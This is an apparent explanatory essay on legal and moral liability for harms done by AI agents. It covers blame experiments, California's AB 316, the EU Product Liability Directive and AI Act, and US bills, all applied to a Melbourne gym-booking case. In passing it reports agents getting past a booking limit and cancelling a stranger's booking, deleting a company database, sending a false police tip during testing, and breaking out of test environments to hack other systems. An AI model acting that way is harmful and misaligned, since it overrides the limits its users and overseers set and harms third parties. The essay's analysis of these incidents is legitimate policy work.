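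Giving the AI its own goal as well made no significant difference. Brown still received 49 points of blame in the story where he had asked for nothing, which supports Elish's worry.

Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI made the vague request and Brown, the human, hacked the bank. Participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same role. They gave Brown 94 points of blame for choosing to hack the bank, compared with 74 for the AI, and 50 points for making the vague request, compared with 26 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI as less autonomous than humans, even when it does the same thing.

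### Adding the developer

Study 4 added the AI's developer to the stories. In the story where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the story with the vague request, the developer had not tested the AI properly. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both stories, and in the second they blamed it more than they blamed either Brown or the AI.

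When Brown's request was vague, the developer's presence in the story reduced how much people blamed him. Compared with study 2, his ratings fell from 51 to 38 for cause, from 50 to 36 for blame and from 42 to 25 for foreseeability, or by about 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations. They fell even though the new story also had Brown go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised, which might have been expected to increase his blame. When he had ordered the hack, his blame did not fall.

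The AI's ratings were largely unchanged. They fell by five to eight points for the vague request, which was not statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects only how people judge other humans. Their evidence is weak, because a direct test found no significant difference between the fall in Brown's ratings and the fall in the AI's.

Study 5 gives another reason for doubt. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, without adding another human. For the vague request, the blame assigned to Brown fell even further, to 28. Mentioning more parties, or describing the technology in more detail, may be enough to reduce the user's blame. A lawyer defending somebody like Bird would have reason to describe the model, the agent software and the booking system separately.

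### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its four experiments, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, used stories in which a bank employee processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee. The team then did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but it was unclear which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

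The employee received 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI. The effect was small in the first experiment (0.24) and mostly medium-sized in the others (0.40 to 0.71). Participants also saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points in the second experiment. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, so they had not publicly committed to their analysis beforehand.

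The two papers' findings can be reconciled because their stories gave different information about the cause. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI most when the story told them that it had chosen the hack. Nyilasy and colleagues' loan story left the cause open, and people apparently assumed that the human had been in charge. Many real incidents resemble the loan story at first, because outsiders hear about the harm long before anyone publishes a log. Until then, suspicion may fall too heavily on the user.

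In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), an AI system left human overseers with six, four, two or one possible actions. Those with only one felt less responsible if a crash followed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible. An approval step that offers only one choice could likewise leave an AI agent with a supervisor who feels less responsible for what it does.

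### Opinions about blame

Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants continued to hold humans responsible. But Matthias's argument is about who deserves blame, which a survey can't settle. If most people blamed a clerk who could not have prevented a harm, their ratings would be evidence of a moral crumple zone, and the clerk would still not deserve the blame.

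Such studies are better evidence of how juries, customers and voters may react. They also matter to the law more directly, since courts rely partly on common sense when they choose among the causes of a harm. But they have limits even as predictions. For example, Carro and Lagnado's participants read a few paragraphs that presented the facts as settled, and did not hear lawyers dispute them.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

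*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in two of four cases. In one case, which resembled the PocketOS deletion, an AI system had deleted business data and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company supplying the AI and the AI itself. After learning that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, they divided it again among the other three.

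About 36% of participants had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript began with the same split of 40% for the company, 35% for the user, 15% for the AI and 10% for the victim, but reassigned the AI's share differently. One added all 15% to the company's share. Another increased the company's, user's and victim's shares roughly in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and reduced the company's to 30%.

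In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user. Counting all of that blame as misplaced makes sense only if the company should answer for everything its AI does. By a more cautious measure, which counts only cases where the victim's or user's share rose more than proportionally, blame was misplaced in 26 of the 95 judgements for which Nguyen and colleagues could calculate it (27%).

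These changes could cost a victim money. Where the law reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, the third participant's victim would have recovered $75,000 of a $100,000 loss instead of $90,000. Assigning more of the blame to the user can also reduce what the victim recovers if the user can't pay.

Participants seldom changed their judgements to help the victim once they knew the financial consequences. In the last part of the experiment, some were told of a rule under which compensation changes sharply at a certain percentage of fault. Only 10 of their 258 judgements crossed that percentage, compared with 3 of 131 among participants not told of such a rule. One participant, told that a victim who was 50% at fault would receive nothing, reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

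In a real American trial, the verdict form would not list the AI, so jurors would divide the fault among the people and companies from the start. Nobody could then tell how much of the victim's share jurors would have assigned to the AI if the form had listed it.

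## Laws and bills that decide who answers for an agent

American jurors can't assign fault to an AI that isn't on the verdict form, but a defendant's lawyer might still tell them that the AI acted on its own. Legislators have begun to address that excuse and the harder question of who should pay. Their answers are easiest to compare when applied to one claimant, the gym member whom Andrew Bird's agent removed from first place on a Melbourne waitlist. Australian law governs the real case, but suppose it had happened in California or the European Union, and that the member missed a $30 class and later found out why.

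There are five possible defendants. Bird ran the agent, Anthropic trained its model, and the OpenClaw project wrote the agent software. The booking software's supplier left out the check that would have stopped the cancellation, and the gym used that software.

### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46* to state law. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so it covers chatbots as well as agents.

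The third part still lets a defendant raise every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", meaning how much someone else's carelessness contributed.

When Assembly Member Krell introduced California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in January 2025, it contained only the definition and the ban, and covered defendants who "developed or used" AI. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the Senate added the clarification about other defences and evidence in September, a month before the governor signed the bill. The final version also covers defendants who modified the AI. Otherwise, a system provider that had adapted somebody else's model might have argued that it had neither developed nor used it.

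AB 316 denies the same defense to everyone in the chain, so it doesn't help a court decide which of them is responsible. It doesn't create a new duty of care or set a rule for dividing a loss. If the member sued Bird and Anthropic, neither could argue that the agent had acted by itself. Bird could still argue that Anthropic had trained a model that took risky actions without asking, and Anthropic could reply that Bird had not required approval before the agent changed other people's bookings. Both could also blame the booking software's supplier.

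The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be even narrower in practice, because a defendant can use the same facts to make a permitted argument. Bird may not argue that the agent cancelled the booking autonomously, but he may argue that nobody could have expected a booking assistant to do that. Unlike the forbidden argument, an argument about foreseeability leads to questions about what the defendant knew. Anthropic would have to explain its warning that the model could be "overly agentic", and Bird would have to explain what he did after learning that his agent had got past the booking limit.

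The ban doesn't apply to the booking software's supplier unless the supplier also developed, modified or used the AI, so the supplier could argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously. But that argument would do little to help the supplier, because a missing check would let anyone, not just an agent, cancel a stranger's booking.

The member's main difficulty is that Californian negligence law, whether or not AI is involved, generally doesn't compensate a purely financial loss, one that doesn't result from injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. Courts make exceptions where the two sides have a special relationship, but the member had none with Bird or Anthropic. A contract claim against the gym might be simpler,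 if the gym promised in its membership terms to honour the order of its waitlist.

### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, sets out who can be held liable. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules it replaces continue to apply to older products. A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU Monitor gives the same 2026 date as the deadline for passing them.

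The 1985 rules left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes it. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. The directive's preamble treats software developers, including those who provide AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*.

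The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable. A victim must prove a defect, some damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court considers how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can learn after its release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. AB 316 also bars autonomy as a defence, but the directive goes further and specifies who must pay.

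The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer that built it into a product. If a company sold a booking agent that ran on Anthropic's model, and a defect in the model made the agent defective, a victim could claim the full amount from either company. Anthropic could avoid liability if the defect came from the agent's design, for example because the other company had left out an approval step. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. No contract can remove a victim's rights, so a disclaimer in a product's terms of use would not protect the company.

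Manufacturers also have a "development risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak if an agent acted without permission, since developers publish warnings that agents can do this.

### The losses that count

The directive compensates only people, not companies. It covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself. According to the preamble, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination should not by themselves give rise to a claim.

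The gym member would therefore get nothing, because a missed class is an economic loss and the booking that the agent deleted was part of the gym's business records. PocketOS and Hugging Face would get nothing either, because they are companies, and the database PocketOS lost held professional data. Scott Shambaugh is a person, but the directive's list does not include damage to reputation. The directive makes it much clearer that an agent is a product, but it covers almost none of the harm that agents did in these cases.

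The EU's new Product Liability Directive may not cover some of what chatbots do, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar principle under the old rules to an Austrian newspaper's health column, which had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The supplier of a chatbot that gave the same advice might rely on this case, although a victim could reply that the defect was in the software that wrote the advice. The case would not help a company whose agent had deleted somebody's files, because the harm would not have come from information.

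### How the directive helps with proof

Suppose the agent had also wiped a training diary that the member kept in the gym's app for private use, and that restoring it cost €400. This loss would be covered, and the claim might proceed as follows:

1. The member presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the app's deletion notice and the agent's message about the missing check.
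2. The court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. It limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
3. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage.
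4. If the defendant does comply but the evidence is too complex, the court can still help. It must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof remains excessively difficult and the member has shown that what they allege is likely.
5. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

This would have helped the cloud provider's customers in the Singapore test case if the thieves had destroyed the customers' private files, because the companies held nearly all the technical evidence. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify a presumption. A claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and a re-creation like the one Aikido made of the gym incident could provide some of the evidence for that.

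The disclosure order applies to a defendant, so the member must already know whom to sue. If they knew only that the diary had vanished, they could reasonably start with the booking software's supplier. The supplier would be the best defendant anyway, because a missing security check is a plausible defect and the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act also contributed to the damage.

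### Providers, deployers and private users

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and use AI. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A deployer or another company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on the system or substantially modifying it.

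The two laws would treat the parties in the gym case like this:

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Position under the directive if the diary was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Provider of a general-purpose model | Possibly liable, as a manufacturer of software |
| OpenClaw project | Mostly exempt, as free and open-source software outside the high-risk categories | Exempt if it develops and supplies the software outside any commercial activity |
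| Bird | None, because his use was private | Not liable, because he used the agent privately and did not sell it |
| Booking software's supplier | None, unless its product contains AI | Liable if the missing check was a defect that caused the loss |
| Gym | None | Normally not liable, because it made none of the software |

Anthropic's liability is uncertain because Bird connected the model to OpenClaw himself, and the rule on components is written for cases where a manufacturer put the parts together. The member would probably have to argue that the model itself was a defective product. If a company had sold Bird a finished agent, that company would be the manufacturer and would answer for any open-source software in it.

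The AI Act gives the member no right to compensation. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Deployers of high-risk systems have duties of human oversight and record-keeping, but booking a gym class is not a high-risk use. The member could complain to a national regulator, which might fine a company that had broken the rules, but the member would receive none of the money. A company's breach of a safety rule could also help a victim's claim under the directive if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of damage.

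### The directive that the EU abandoned

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI did, if the defendant had broken a duty of care and the fault had probably influenced the AI's behavior. National law would have decided which losses were covered. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

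This presumption would have applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with how the AI operated, or if they had been required and able to set its operating conditions and had failed to do so. Bird chose what his agent could access, so the member would have had an argument against him. The member would still have had to prove that Bird was at fault and that national law compensates a lost place in a gym class. Many countries allow compensation for such losses reluctantly or not at all.

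In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. They also discussed who should answer for harm during testing, before a product goes on sale. The revised directive is weak here because a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. The main driver of the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

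### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration would mostly rely on the courts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

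There is a reasonable case for this. Regulators have to predict which precautions will work, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for the cheapest effective ones itself. Some of the administration's opponents also think existing law is strong enough. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has called for enforcing current law against AI companies.

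But this approach works only if existing law makes somebody liable. Eastland cites legal experts who doubt that existing law is strong enough, and notes that few precedents address who must pay for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does leave nobody liable in many such cases, because it requires intent. It is less clear that negligence law does, although the gym member would probably lose a negligence claim as well.

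*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Such gaps can arise under the laws above. AB 316 stops a developer from blaming its model's autonomy but doesn't establish that the developer owed the victim anything. Negligence law may not cover the loss, and the hacking law requires a state of mind that the developer probably didn't have. The developer's contracts may also pass the risk to customers.

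Lawsuits are a particularly weak deterrent when many people each lose a little. Suppose a flaw in an agent costs 10,000 people $30 each, and the developer could have prevented this $300,000 loss for $50,000. If only ten of those people find out and sue, the developer pays $300 in damages, so it has no financial reason to fix the flaw, even if it is strictly liable and loses every case. A class action, in which one case covers many victims, could change this, but somebody has to discover the flaw first.

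Compulsory disclosure would help with discovery, and the administration has moved in that direction. On 9 October, just after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. The Force has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), which is hard to distinguish from a new rule.

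### The FTC chair's remarks

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, doesn't need a victim to sue. In *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, Bolt (2026) reports that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies in September that the humans who operate "rogue" AI are responsible for it, not the tool. Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

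Ferguson's warning rules out the same excuse as AB 316, and neither specifies which people should be held responsible. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, takes the warning to mean that liability follows the instruction. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to fall on those who designed the instructions, granted the agent its authority and controlled the evidence. In the gym case, Bird's liability under Hennis's reading depends on whether his message was an instruction at all. Brinsa's reading would include Bird for the access he gave the agent, and perhaps Anthropic and OpenClaw for the instructions they built in.

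Ferguson was more cautious two years earlier. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls Ferguson's dissent when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the FTC's powers and could discourage innovation. The two positions are compatible because a person had to post Rytr's text before it could deceive anyone, whereas an agent can do the harmful act itself. A model developer whose customer had built the agent could still cite the dissent in its defence.

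The FTC's position does little to help the gym member. Only the FTC can enforce the relevant part of its statute, so the member could complain but not sue. Bird was not running a business, but the FTC could investigate Anthropic for an unfair practice. An unfair practice must cause a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The member could not have avoided the cancellation, but one missed class is hardly substantial. Small losses can count as substantial if they affect many people, so the FTC would be better placed to act if 10,000 people had each missed a class.

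Zweifel-Keegan adds that consumer protection law covers what autonomous agents do, but criminal hacking laws may not. The FTC could therefore hold a company responsible for conduct that prosecutors could not charge under hacking laws.

### The SAFE AI Act and other bills

Several members of Congress want to make developers directly liable. The broadest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models.

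The gym member's case fits that description well. The member was a third party, Anthropic did not intend the cancellation, and its model produced the request that caused it. If the final text imposes liability without fault, the member would have a claim against Anthropic, which can afford to pay, without having to show that the company was careless. The member would still need a covered loss, and the sponsors may not have intended to cover a loss of $30.

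Anthropic's liability depends largely on whose intention counts. If an action is unintended whenever the developer did not want it, Anthropic could be liable even if Bird deliberately ordered the cancellation. If the user's intention also matters, the court would have to decide what Bird meant by his message, and Anthropic could argue that the agent did what he asked.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy argues that developers should have to show they have done their homework before wide release, and that Utah and other states should be free to set their own safeguards. AB 316 could therefore remain in force.

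The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gives further reasons for holding developers liable in its model bills. It argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can't test or fix a model. Its product liability bill would void such contracts and treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Giving a model access to a booking system is a foreseeable use, so Anthropic would remain the manufacturer in Bird's case. The institute's separate strict liability bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't apply to a missed gym class.

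The main argument against this kind of liability is that a developer doesn't control everything its model does. Eastland notes that the end user also shapes a model's behaviour, and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do. Anthropic could not have added an approval step to Bird's setup or repaired the gym's booking software. If developers had to pay for such failures anyway, they might restrict which agent software could use their models. That would prevent some harm, but careful users would lose a useful tool.

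Other proposals divide liability differently, and none had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Whom the gym member might sue |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers, for models' unintended actions against third parties | Anthropic |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers, even if they took reasonable care | Anthropic, and perhaps OpenClaw if it counts as a developer |
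| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents, for hacking | Anthropic or Bird, if the cancellation counts as hacking |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for defective products; deployers, for misuse or unauthorised changes | Anthropic, and possibly Bird |

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy has both criminal and civil provisions (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc describes a more limited duty, under which developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This is closer to negligence than the CLAIM Act is. Supporters in the Senate argue that holding both makers and users liable would give companies more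 incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, treats private users differently than the EU's AI Act does. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates a covered product, including for "personal" use, so Bird would be one. He might also be a developer, because that term includes a person who substantially modifies a product for their own use. As a deployer, he could ask the court to dismiss the claim against him if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Anthropic would probably meet both conditions. The rule would spare an ordinary user the cost of a lawsuit while still leaving the victim someone to sue.

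Senate negotiators have also discussed a general duty of care for AI companies. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would override state AI laws. Claimants would gain a duty of care that AB 316 doesn't give them, but if the override extended to AB 316, defendants in California could again argue that the AI had acted on its own.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the main bills on advanced AI but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the liability rules were among those measures and Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the rules would take effect in July 2028, more than two years after the agent cancelled the booking in Melbourne.
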